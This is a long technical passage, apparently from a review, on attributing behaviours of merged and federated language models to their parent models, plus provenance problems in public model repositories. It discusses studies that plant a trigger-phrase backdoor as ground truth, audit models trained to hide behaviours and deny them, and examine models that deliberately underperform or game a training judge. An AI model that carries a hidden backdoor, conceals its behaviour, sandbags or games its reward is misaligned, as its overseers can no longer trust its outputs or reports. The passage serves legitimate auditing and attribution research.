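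They come from federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends every client the same model, each client fine-tunes its copy on private data, and the server averages the copies into a new shared model. This usually repeats for many rounds. The standard rule, FedAvg, gives each client a coefficient proportional to the size of its dataset. Each round therefore produces a weighted average of models tuned from the same base. The clients' models are the parents, and the previous shared model is the base.

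### TraceFL and ProToken

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, built a method of this kind for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Each unit of the shared network multiplies its inputs by weights that are an average of the clients' weights. Its total is therefore the same average of the totals that the clients' own weights would give. TraceFL credits client $k$ with this contribution to unit $j$:

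$$c_j\,p_k\sum_i w_k^i z^i$$

Here $z^i$ are the unit's inputs in the shared model, $w_k^i$ are the client's weights for those inputs, and $p_k$ is the client's coefficient. The gradient $c_j$ measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the unit's output. The client's total is the sum of its contributions over all units, with later layers counting for more.

In tests on image and text classifiers, the client with the highest total had training examples of the predicted label about 99 per cent of the time. This test is lenient because several clients may hold the same label, and naming any of them counts as correct. In a stricter test, the experimenters changed one label in the data of one client out of ten, then traced the shared model's mistakes. TraceFL identified the faulty client 99.3 per cent of the time on average. An older method, FedDebug, identified it 32 per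 cent of the time on the image tasks.

Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, extended the idea to language models, which generate a reply one token at a time. For each token, ProToken takes four steps:

1. Run the merged model, take the most likely next token, and save the input that each monitored layer received.
2. Calculate the gradient of that token's logit (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) with respect to each monitored layer's output.
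3. Feed the saved input to the matching layer of every parent, and record the output.
4. Take the inner product of each parent's output with the gradient, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

A parent's score for the whole reply is the sum over tokens $j$ and monitored layers $\ell$:

$$S_i = \sum_j\sum_\ell \left\langle h_{i,j}^{\ell},\, g_j^{\ell}\right\rangle$$

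where $h_{i,j}^{\ell}$ is the layer's output with parent $i$'s weights and $g_j^{\ell}$ is the gradient. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

ProToken names the parent with the largest $P_i$.

In each of the last few blocks, the method monitors only the final weight matrix in the attention part and the final one in the MLP part. Gill and colleagues chose late blocks because these tend to hold the most task-specific information, and because monitoring everything would be too slow. They estimate that for a model with 1 billion parameters and five clients, tracking every unit for a 100-token reply would take 500 billion calculations.

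Suppose the merged model is about to produce the word "options", and a monitored layer has just two outputs, with a gradient of (0.5, 0.1). The three parents each have a share of one third:

| Weights used in the layer | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | (3, 1) | 1.6 |
| Code | (1, 6) | 1.1 |
| Role-play | (2, 2) | 1.2 |
| Merged model | (2, 3) | 1.3 |
| Base model | (2, 2) | 1.2 |

The medical parent ranks first, with 44 per cent after the softmax. The code parent's output is larger, but most of it is in the second number, which hardly affects this word. The merged model's score is the average of the three parents' scores, as expected when linear layers are averaged.

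If a reply has 20 tokens and each gives these same scores, the totals are 32, 22 and 24, and the softmax gives the medical parent over 99.9 per cent. The percentage has grown only because the reply is longer, since the scores for each token are no further apart than before, so it is not the probability that the medical parent is responsible.

### Planted triggers as ground truth

To measure how accurate such a method is, researchers need replies whose source they already know. The source of an ordinary reply is unknown, because the model may have learned the same thing from several clients or in pretraining. Gill and colleagues therefore trained two of six clients on data in which a nonsense trigger phrase, "BadMagic" surrounded by exclamation marks, always led to the same one-sentence refusal. When the shared model was later given the phrase and produced that refusal, the behaviour must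 have come from one or both of those clients.

The test used four small chat models from the Gemma, SmolLM, Qwen and Llama families, with 270 million to 1 billion parameters. Each was trained separately on medical, financial, mathematical and coding data, for 16 combinations. Every client had 2,048 examples, and training lasted ten rounds. ProToken identified one of the two trigger clients 98.62 per cent of the time on average.

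Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so this is a strong result for the case it covers. Accuracy in individual tests ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, partly because each test used only five prompts, so one error lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Accuracy was lowest in the first one or two rounds, when the shared model had only weakly learned the trigger. A merge of three finished models resembles the first round because the parents have been averaged only once. But its parents have usually had much more training than a client gets in one round, so the low early figures may not apply to such a merge.

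A larger test had 55 clients, 25 of them with the trigger, and ten clients were chosen at random for each round. ProToken was right 92.00 per cent of the time with Gemma and 95.24 per cent with Qwen. The larger number of clients makes this test harder, but it is also made easier by having 25 correct answers, since a random guess would be right about 45 per cent of the time.

The gradient is essential. When Gill and colleagues used one layer at a time in the six-client setting, average accuracy was 66.34 per cent with the gradient and 35.71 per cent without it. The second figure is barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, though they describe it as a meaningful signal. A parent's activity inside the network is therefore poor evidence of responsibility unless the investigator also knows whether that activity affected the words in the reply.

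A fixed refusal planted behind a trigger is unusually easy to trace, because every word of it belongs to the behaviour and nothing in the other four clients' training would have taught it. Reckless financial advice can take thousands of forms, and most of its words, such as "you", "the" and "house", would also appear in sensible advice. ProToken gives all tokens equal weight, so a parent that merely tends to write in the reply's style could outscore the one that the recklessness came from. Gill and colleagues did not test a diffuse trait like this. An investigator could reduce the problem by scoring only the words that make the advice reckless, or by subtracting each parent's score for a cautious reply to the same question.

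The trigger test also doesn't require the method to find every source, since two clients had learned the refusal and naming either one counted as correct. For a developer repairing a merge of two faulty parents, that answer would identify at most one of them. The full list of scores is more useful than the top-scoring client alone, because in the six-client tests both trigger clients received high percentages and the other four received almost nothing.

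An investigator can use a planted trigger to test ProToken on their own merge. They could train a copy of the medical parent to respond to a trigger, rebuild the merge with that copy, and check whether ProToken attributes the triggered output to it. This works only if the trigger survives the merge, which depends on the merge operator and the parent's share of the merge.

### When the base model is responsible

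ProToken always attributes a reply to a parent, even when the base model would have given the same reply. Each parent's layer is the base model's layer plus that parent's update, so its score is the base's score plus the effect of the update. In the example above, the base's score is 1.2, and the medical, code and role-play updates add 0.4, −0.1 and 0. The softmax depends only on the differences between the parents' scores, so the base's 1.2 cancels out, even though it makes up most of the merged model's score of 1.3.

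Gill and colleagues acknowledge that a reply may come from knowledge the base model already had. Their test did not show how the method behaves in that case, because they scored only replies that contained the planted refusal. Anyone who has the base model can easily check whether it gives the reckless advice about the redundancy payment nearly as high a probability as the merged model does. If so, there is little for the ranking of the parents to explain.

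*ProToken*'s formula also leaves out the parents' coefficients. This made no difference in the experiments, where all clients had equally large datasets and therefore equal coefficients. Suppose the medical parent's coefficient is 0.2 and the others' are 0.4 each, and assume for simplicity that the gradient and layer outputs stay the same. ProToken still gives the medical parent 1.6, although that parent's update has half the influence of an equally strong update from either of the others.

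Multiplying each score by the parent's share, as TraceFL does, creates a different error. The scores become 0.32 for medical, 0.44 for code and 0.48 for role-play. The role-play parent now scores highest, although its update has no effect here, because its score includes a large part of the base model's contribution. A better method for a merge would multiply each share by the effect of that parent's update alone and list the base model separately. Neither method does this, but it would give scores of 0.08 for medical, −0.04 for code and 0 for role-play.

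*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) provides evidence that subtracting the common starting point matters in practice. The paper tries to identify clients that trained on watermarked documents, which leave a statistical trace in a model's output. Three of ten clients used such documents to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B over five rounds. Running the watermark detector directly on each client's model flagged 57 to 71 per cent of the clients that had not used them, depending on the set-up. All the clients had started from a shared model that already carried the trace from earlier rounds.

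Their remedy is to subtract the shared model's own score:

$$z_i = \text{score}(\theta + \Delta_i) - \text{score}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the shared model at the start of the round and $\Delta_i$ is the client's update. With this change, the test found every client that had used the documents and flagged no innocent ones, in all four main set-ups. Each set-up included only 21 checks of innocent clients, so a small rate of false accusations remains possible. Unlike ProToken, FedAttr compares each client's score with a fixed cut-off, so it can name several clients or none.

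The same subtraction makes sense for a merge. If the medical parent gives reckless advice in 30 per cent of replies and the base model does so in 28 per cent, the parent's own contribution is small. But part of FedAttr's accuracy comes from combining the differences over several rounds, and the combined scores did not pass the cut-off until the second round. A single merge allows only one comparison, so an investigator would need more prompts to reach the same confidence.

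### What happens between layers

For a given input, the parents' contributions to each linear layer that ProToken monitors add up to that layer's output. But the input comes from earlier layers, which all the parents helped to shape. A parent that changed the early layers therefore affects the output of every later layer, and ProToken gives it no credit for this when it monitors only late layers.

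The toy network with output $w_2w_1x$ shows how ProToken can pick the wrong parent when it monitors only some of the layers. Both weights are 1 in the base model and the input is 1. Suppose the code parent raises $w_1$ to 2, the role-play parent raises $w_2$ to 1.1, and the merge averages the two parents, so $w_1$ is 1.5, $w_2$ is 1.05 and the output is 1.575. Resetting $w_1$ to its base value lowers the output by 0.525, while resetting $w_2$ lowers it by only 0.075, so the code parent has seven times the effect. But if ProToken monitors only the second layer, the code parent scores 1.5 and the role-play parent 1.65, so it attributes the output to the role-play parent. If it monitors both layers, the code parent scores 3.6 and the role-play parent 2.7, which puts the code parent first.

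Gill and colleagues varied the number of monitored layers, from the last three to nearly all of them, and found 100 per cent accuracy every time. This result supports monitoring only the late layers for planted triggers, though they tested each model with only five prompts. It doesn't show that the late layers are enough for a trait that fine-tuning has spread through the network.

Monitoring every layer still wouldn't show whether two parents produced an output jointly. If the reckless advice needs both the role-play parent's swagger and the code parent's tendency to omit caveats, each parent's score depends on inputs and gradients that the other helped to produce. ProToken has no term for their combined effect, so it ranks one above the other, just as it would if one parent were the sole cause. The experiments didn't test any behaviour that required two clients. A removal test would detect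 the combination.

With other merge operators, the parents' contributions may not add up to the merged output even within a layer. In the earlier TIES example, the medical parent's update of +3 lost the sign election, and the merged update was −2. Suppose the layer's input is 1 and raising this weight makes the word "options" more likely. ProToken would give the medical parent the highest score because of its +3, although the merge lowered this weight, which makes the word less likely. Someone with the full recipe could score the updates that TIES used (0, −1 and −1) instead of the originals.

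DARE causes less of a problem because its rescaling should keep scores from the original parents right on average, though with random errors for any particular reply. An investigator who knows the seed can remove these errors by scoring the updates that DARE kept. Gill and colleagues tested only FedAvg, so the accuracy they reported is evidence about averaging, not about TIES or DARE.

ProToken is therefore most useful for choosing which parent to remove first. It needs no new merges, and it took between one and two seconds on the models tested. If it ranks the medical parent first for the reply about the redundancy payment, the investigator should also score some harmless replies. If the same parent ranks first on those too, the reason may only be that it has the largest task vector.

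### Training a model to report its own behaviours

Another approach is to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduced the method, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended it to larger models and many more kinds of behaviour in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, giving each a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on all the copies, so that adding it to any copy made that copy describe its own behaviour. Finally, they trained the adapter further by rewarding accurate descriptions over invented ones.

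The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. With ten guesses per model, an automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. *LoRAcles* (2026) has since reported the best results on AuditBench with a different design, a language model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them.

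Shenoy and colleagues did not test a merge of several parents. Their nearest case is a single model with 52 related behaviours, all serving a hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated judge used in training. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. The answers with the adapter never stated the hidden aim. If a merge behaves similarly, the adapter might reveal several of its habits but miss both the others and the reason for them.

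*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) uses merges as training data. Adapters trained to describe a fine-tuned model's behaviour tend to memorise the limited number of models available for training. WaXup creates more by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the adapter to describe both behaviours. For the AuditBench experiments, 520 models yielded 16,778 merged pairs, and a language model wrote a combined description for each pair. When merges made up three quarters of the training examples, the share of correct self-reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31 per cent.

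Boëlle and colleagues measured that gain on unmerged models with one hidden behaviour each, so it is indirect evidence that an averaged model keeps readable traces of both parents. Randomly rescaling single models during training helped less, so the benefit doesn't come only from seeing updates of different sizes. During training on AuditBench-style behaviours, the prompt told each merged model that it contained a mixture of two behaviours. An investigator with an unknown merge wouldn't know how many behaviours to mention in the prompt.

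The combined descriptions have a further problem. They are correct only if a merge of two models behaves like both of them, but dilution can remove a behaviour almost completely. An adapter trained as in WaXup might still report the lost behaviour, because its training rewards describing what the parents learned. That report could be a useful clue to the merge's history but wrong about its present behaviour.

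Both methods identify behaviours, but neither identifies a parent. If the adapter reports that the merged model encourages risky investments, the investigator can apply it to the medical, code and role-play parents separately and see which produce the same report. A match is a reason to test that parent further, but it has the same weakness as any test of a parent alone. An investigator could instead train an adapter to name the parents, but comparing the merged model's weights with those of a list of candidates already identifies them and estimates their shares.

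A report may also describe a behaviour that was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on two base models that already had a hidden behaviour, but did not train the adapters to report it. The adapters still produced correct descriptions 8 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when fine-tuning added the behaviour later. A merged model's report of a behaviour therefore doesn't establish that any parent introduced it.

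False reports are the most serious practical problem. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training examples to models that don't have them. Replies from two models that deliberately underperform reported this kind of behaviour 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that don't. A common false report is that a model plays down medical emergencies, which an investigator who already suspects the medical parent could easily take as confirmation. Running the same adapter on a merge of three harmless parents would show how often it produces this false report.

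## Evidence from public model repositories

In most experiments so far, researchers trained the parents themselves or chose ones whose behaviour they already knew. Someone investigating a merge of public models has to rely on what the models' makers documented, which is often very little.

### What the records leave out

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation and that fewer than 30 per cent have a parent listed. The count that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, in which over 60 per cent have no parent listed, therefore understates the gap. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger count of 1.92 million models, of which 29.6 per cent had the tag for a base model and 7.1 per cent had any training data listed. Developers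 trained some of these models from scratch, so those models have no parent to list and the true rate of omission is lower than 70 per cent.

A model card may name a more distant ancestor instead of the direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined 500 of the more informative cards and estimated that fewer than half named the actual parent. Many named only the family's original model. If the medical parent's card says only "Llama", for example, it may omit an intermediate model trained on careless answers.

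Documentation also gets sparser with each generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with wording typical of automatic generation. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9 per cent of model publishers and 31.4 per cent of model users had been able to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse.

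Models that influenced a parent only through its training data are also hard to trace. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an AI agent that reads papers, model cards and code to find these links. In four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, including models that had written training data, filtered it or judged other models' answers. Some chains were eight steps long, and the developers did not know about some of the links. The total is a lower bound, because the agent can find only what someone has disclosed.

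### An adapter that damaged a merge

Before merging an adapter, Aharon and colleagues checked that its configuration file named exactly the base model in use and that its task vector had a total size above 1. They tested 80 adapters found by searching Hugging Face, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six (7.5 per cent) passed, all for Llama. Eighteen would not load. Of the 62 that did, 41 named a different base and 11 were nearly empty.

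The 92.5 per cent failure rate is better evidence of how often someone relying on search results would pick an unsuitable adapter than of how many public adapters are broken. An adapter for version 0.2 of Mistral failed the check for version 0.3, but it may work well on its own base.

To find out how much harm such adapters do, Aharon and colleagues started with four sound ones, for maths, code, medicine and general language tasks, and added the two defective ones found earlier. They combined the adapters by a plain sum, with a coefficient of 1 for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of programming:

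| Adapters in the merge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Four sound | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| Four sound and the near-empty one | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| Four sound and the wrong-base one | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| All six | 36.7 | 42.7 |
| Maths, general language and both defective | 49.1 | 40.2 |

The wrong-base adapter clearly caused the large fall on GSM8K. Aharon and colleagues had the file for every candidate, and they added the two defective adapters separately. The fall of 23.4 points was also about twelve times its standard error. (Their text gives 22.2 points, apparently because it subtracts from an earlier run of the four-adapter merge that scored 60.3.)

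The same adapter can be the main cause of one fault in a merge and a minor cause of another. The evidence against the wrong-base adapter is much weaker on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. It lowered the score by 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, after the four sound adapters had already lowered it by 15.2.

The reason the wrong-base adapter did so much damage is less certain. Aharon and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. But the adapter's task vector has a size of 46, compared with 16.6 for the largest sound one, so adding it moves the merge almost three times as far from the base. The near-empty adapter does not control for size. Aharon and colleagues did not test the wrong-base adapter alone on GSM8K, on Llama-3, or at a smaller coefficient. If it also ruins arithmetic on Llama-3, its training is at fault and the wrong label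 matters little. If scaling the adapter down removes the harm, a smaller coefficient would have been enough.

The last two rows of the table show how an investigator could blame the wrong parents. With both defective adapters present, adding the code and medical adapters cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.1 to 36.7 per cent. Alone, the code adapter had lowered the score by 2.2 points and the medical one had raised it by 1.6, which is within the noise. Someone who started with all six adapters and removed these two would have seen accuracy rise by 12.4 points, and might have blamed them even though they were almost harmless on their own. The four sound adapters interacted much less with one another. Their separate effects on GSM8K add up to a loss of 10.6 points, and merging all four lost 9.2.

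A quick test of behaviour did not expose the wrong-base adapter. On ten short prompts, it chose the same next token as the base model eight times, and the sound adapters did so six to eight times. However, the wrong-base adapter's configuration file listed Llama-3 as the base. Reading that file is easier than any test of the model, but this check works only if the adapter's maker filled in the file correctly.

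### When a parent's label is a poor guide

The adapter labelled "math" lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.7 points when Aharon and colleagues ran it alone. They searched for the best coefficient for each sound adapter, trying −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on 200 training questions. The best coefficient for the maths adapter was −0.5, which moves the merge away from what that adapter learned. On the full test, the merge with the chosen coefficients scored 67.2 per cent, compared with 60.3 for the plain sum. A merge with all four coefficients set to 0.5 scored 70.5, about the same as the unmerged model, so the negative coefficient was not the best repair.

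The search was noisy. Going by its description, the chosen recipe appears three times in the results, with scores of 49, 47 and 34 per cent, although the same model should give the same answers each time. A recipe that left out the maths adapter, by setting its coefficient to zero, scored 43.5 per cent in the search, but Aharon and colleagues did not try it on the full test. The evidence therefore supports using less of the maths adapter, but does not show that subtracting it is better than leaving it out.

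Negative coefficients matter for attribution because they let a parent cause a behaviour it never showed. Suppose the role-play parent had learned to warn people about debt, and an automatic search gave it a coefficient of −0.5 because that raised a benchmark score. The merged model might become more willing to recommend borrowing against the house, but testing the role-play parent alone would show only that it warns people about debt.

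Some of the single-adapter effects were different on Mistral. A maths adapter raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.9 points, whereas the Llama one had lowered it. These were different adapters, however. The Mistral adapter's name suggests it was trained on GSM8K-style problems, while the Llama adapter was trained on MATH, a harder collection. The Mistral adapter in the "general language" role, apparently built for calling software functions judging by its name, lowered the score by 13.3 points, compared with 5.3 for its Llama counterpart. A category such as "maths" or "medical" is therefore too vague to predict what a parent will do, and an investigator should test the actual file.

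The two Mistral adapters together lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, about half the 10.4 points expected from their separate effects. The difference is a little under two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that the adapters interact.

### Merges of many public models

With more parents, the question of which one is responsible may have no useful answer. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models. The fine-tunes had overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes. The study merged random sets of 2 to 12 fine-tunes with six operators and averaged the accuracy over 16 benchmarks.

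Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and the fine-tunes as a group scored 1.1 points below it on average. Yet every task-arithmetic merge of six or more fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues made beat the base, and merging all twelve gained 1.0 point on average. TIES gained only 0.1 with all twelve, and Iso-C, which evens out the strength of the different directions in the merged task vector, lost 5.4. For three of the four base models, the task-arithmetic merge of all twelve also beat the best single parent.

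The parents' separate effects add up to a loss, so no one can divide the merge's gain among them by testing each parent alone. The merges probably did better because combining many task vectors dilutes each one's peculiarities and keeps what several share. The choice of parents mattered more in small merges. About half of the pairs beat their base model, compared with 88 per cent of the sets of four. However, some of the agreement among larger merges was inevitable, because any two sets of ten drawn from the same twelve parents share at least eight.

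These averages would not reveal a narrow fault. For example, a merged model could recommend buying options to every user with a redundancy payment and still score the same on science questions and common-sense reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence about general ability than about which unwanted behaviours persist in a large merge.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested whether public adapters pass on anything useful at all. They collected 958 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to improve its performance on 62 tasks. For each task, they had 100 examples, which they used to tune the merge coefficients and to train a new adapter for that task. These are the average accuracies:

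| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone | 46.7 |
| With 30 public adapters | 65.2 |
| With the new adapter for the task | 65.7 |
| With the new adapter and 30 public ones | 67.5 |
| With the new adapter and 30 sets of random numbers | 67.2 |

Once the new adapter was in the merge, choosing public adapters at random worked about as well as choosing those that scored best on the task. Random numbers with the same spread as the public adapters' weights did nearly as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters mainly act as regularisation, helping the model avoid fitting the few examples too closely.

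Replacing the public adapters with random numbers shows that almost any weights would have produced the same gain in accuracy. So if an investigator removes the adapters and accuracy falls by two points, the drop does not show that they contributed knowledge from their training.

Some public adapters may also have contained little to transfer. Liu and colleagues removed files with the wrong shapes or abnormal values but describe no check for near-empty adapters. In Aharon and colleagues' sample, 10 of the 35 Llama adapters that loaded were nearly empty. Adapters can transfer useful knowledge when they are closely related to the task. When Liu and colleagues used adapters they had trained on similar tasks, the merges improved more, but this advantage shrank to the level obtained with random numbers as they excluded the most relevant adapters. They could not determine why the public adapters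 helped so little, partly because the adapters' records were sparse.

### Two traits traced to an ancestor

The makers of public merges have sometimes spread a known fault from one model to many others. UDKai deliberately trained its model Garrulus on a slightly modified version of Winogrande, a common-sense reasoning test, and disclosed this on the model card. Training on test material, known as contamination, can raise a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, a maintainer of the Open LLM Leaderboard agreed that the model looked contaminated and flagged it. UDKai also released Turdus, described as a less contaminated version.

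Other people then used Garrulus and Turdus in merges. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed merges that contained one or the other. The list included NexoNimbus-7B, which used Garrulus, and a later merge that used NexoNimbus. At that time, every 7-billion-parameter model that ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. The leaderboard's staff flagged the models on the list.

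MichaelKarpe could trace the contamination because UDKai had admitted it and the makers of the merges had named the parent models. These disclosures are good evidence of lineage, but they do not show how much the contamination raised each merged model's score. Measuring that would require rebuilding the merges without Garrulus or Turdus and running Winogrande again. Another participant argued that Turdus had also inherited contamination from its own ancestors. If so, replacing Turdus with the model that UDKai started from would remove only part of the contamination.

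In the second case, the maker of a merged model did not credit one of its parents. The city government of Rio de Janeiro released a 397-billion-parameter model, Rio 3.5, and credited Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as its base. On 14 June 2026, 00INDEX, in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, reported on behalf of the developer Nex-AGI that Rio was a merge of Qwen and Nex-AGI's own model, Nex-N2-Pro. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) reports that, without the built-in instruction that the model was Rio, 95 of 120 replies to questions about its identity gave its name as Nex and none gave it as Rio.

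As AkitaOnRails points out, these replies alone are weak evidence of a merge, since a model can learn another model's name from its training data. The weights are stronger evidence. Nex-N2-Pro is itself a fine-tune of Qwen, so if Rio is a merge of the two, its task vector should be a scaled copy of Nex's:

$$\theta_{\text{Rio}}-\theta_{\text{Qwen}} \approx \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{Nex}}-\theta_{\text{Qwen}})$$

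Nex-AGI found values of $\alpha$ between about 0.57 and 0.59 in different parts of the network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98 between the two sides. Separately trained models usually have nearly perpendicular task vectors, so a match this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The city's developers then confirmed the merge on the model card for prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. They said they had uploaded the merged model by mistake, instead of a version they had trained further.

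The source of the name is almost as clear as the lineage, because the merge has only one parent besides the base. Removing Nex leaves Qwen, so anyone can complete the removal test by asking Qwen the same 120 questions. If Qwen never calls itself Nex, the name in the merged model came from Nex. The redundancy payment example is harder because removing the medical parent still leaves the code and role-play parents.

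### What a merge record should contain

A person who makes a merge can save later investigators much of this work by keeping a short record:

| Entry | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| A hash of each parent's weight file and of the merged file | Confirm that these are the files the developer used and released |
| The exact base version and tokenizer, with hashes | Detect a parent trained on a different base |
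| The operator, its settings, the software version and the number format | Repeat the same calculation |
| Every coefficient, including its sign and any variation by layer | Rebuild the merge with one parent removed or replaced |
| The merge order, with the weights used at each step | Rebuild a chain of merges |
| The random seed | Reproduce DARE's deletions |
| Test results for the base and for each parent alone | See which behaviours existed before the merge |

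A hash is a short code, computed from a file's contents, that changes if anyone alters the file. Aharon and colleagues published the first part of each adapter's hash so that others can check that they have the same version. Hashing the merged file as well would help catch mistakes such as the wrong upload that Rio's developers reported.

The entry for coefficients should record whether the software rescaled them. Hitit and colleagues give a formula that adds every task vector at full strength, but elsewhere describe the operation as effectively averaging them. With twelve parents, the sum is twelve times as large as the average, so a reader rebuilding the merge needs to know which they used.

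The test results should include the prompts, the replies and the version of the scoring software. When Aharon and colleagues repeated their four-adapter merge, its GSM8K score rose from 60.3 to 61.5 per cent, which they attributed to software updates. A difference of that size doesn't matter beside a fall of 23 points, but it could hide the effect of a parent with a small share, or be mistaken for it. Saved replies also let an investigator look for behaviours that nobody tested for at the time, such as the medical parent's answers to questions about money.

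The developer should also keep copies of the parents. Public files can change or disappear, and a hash can detect a change but can't restore the original file.
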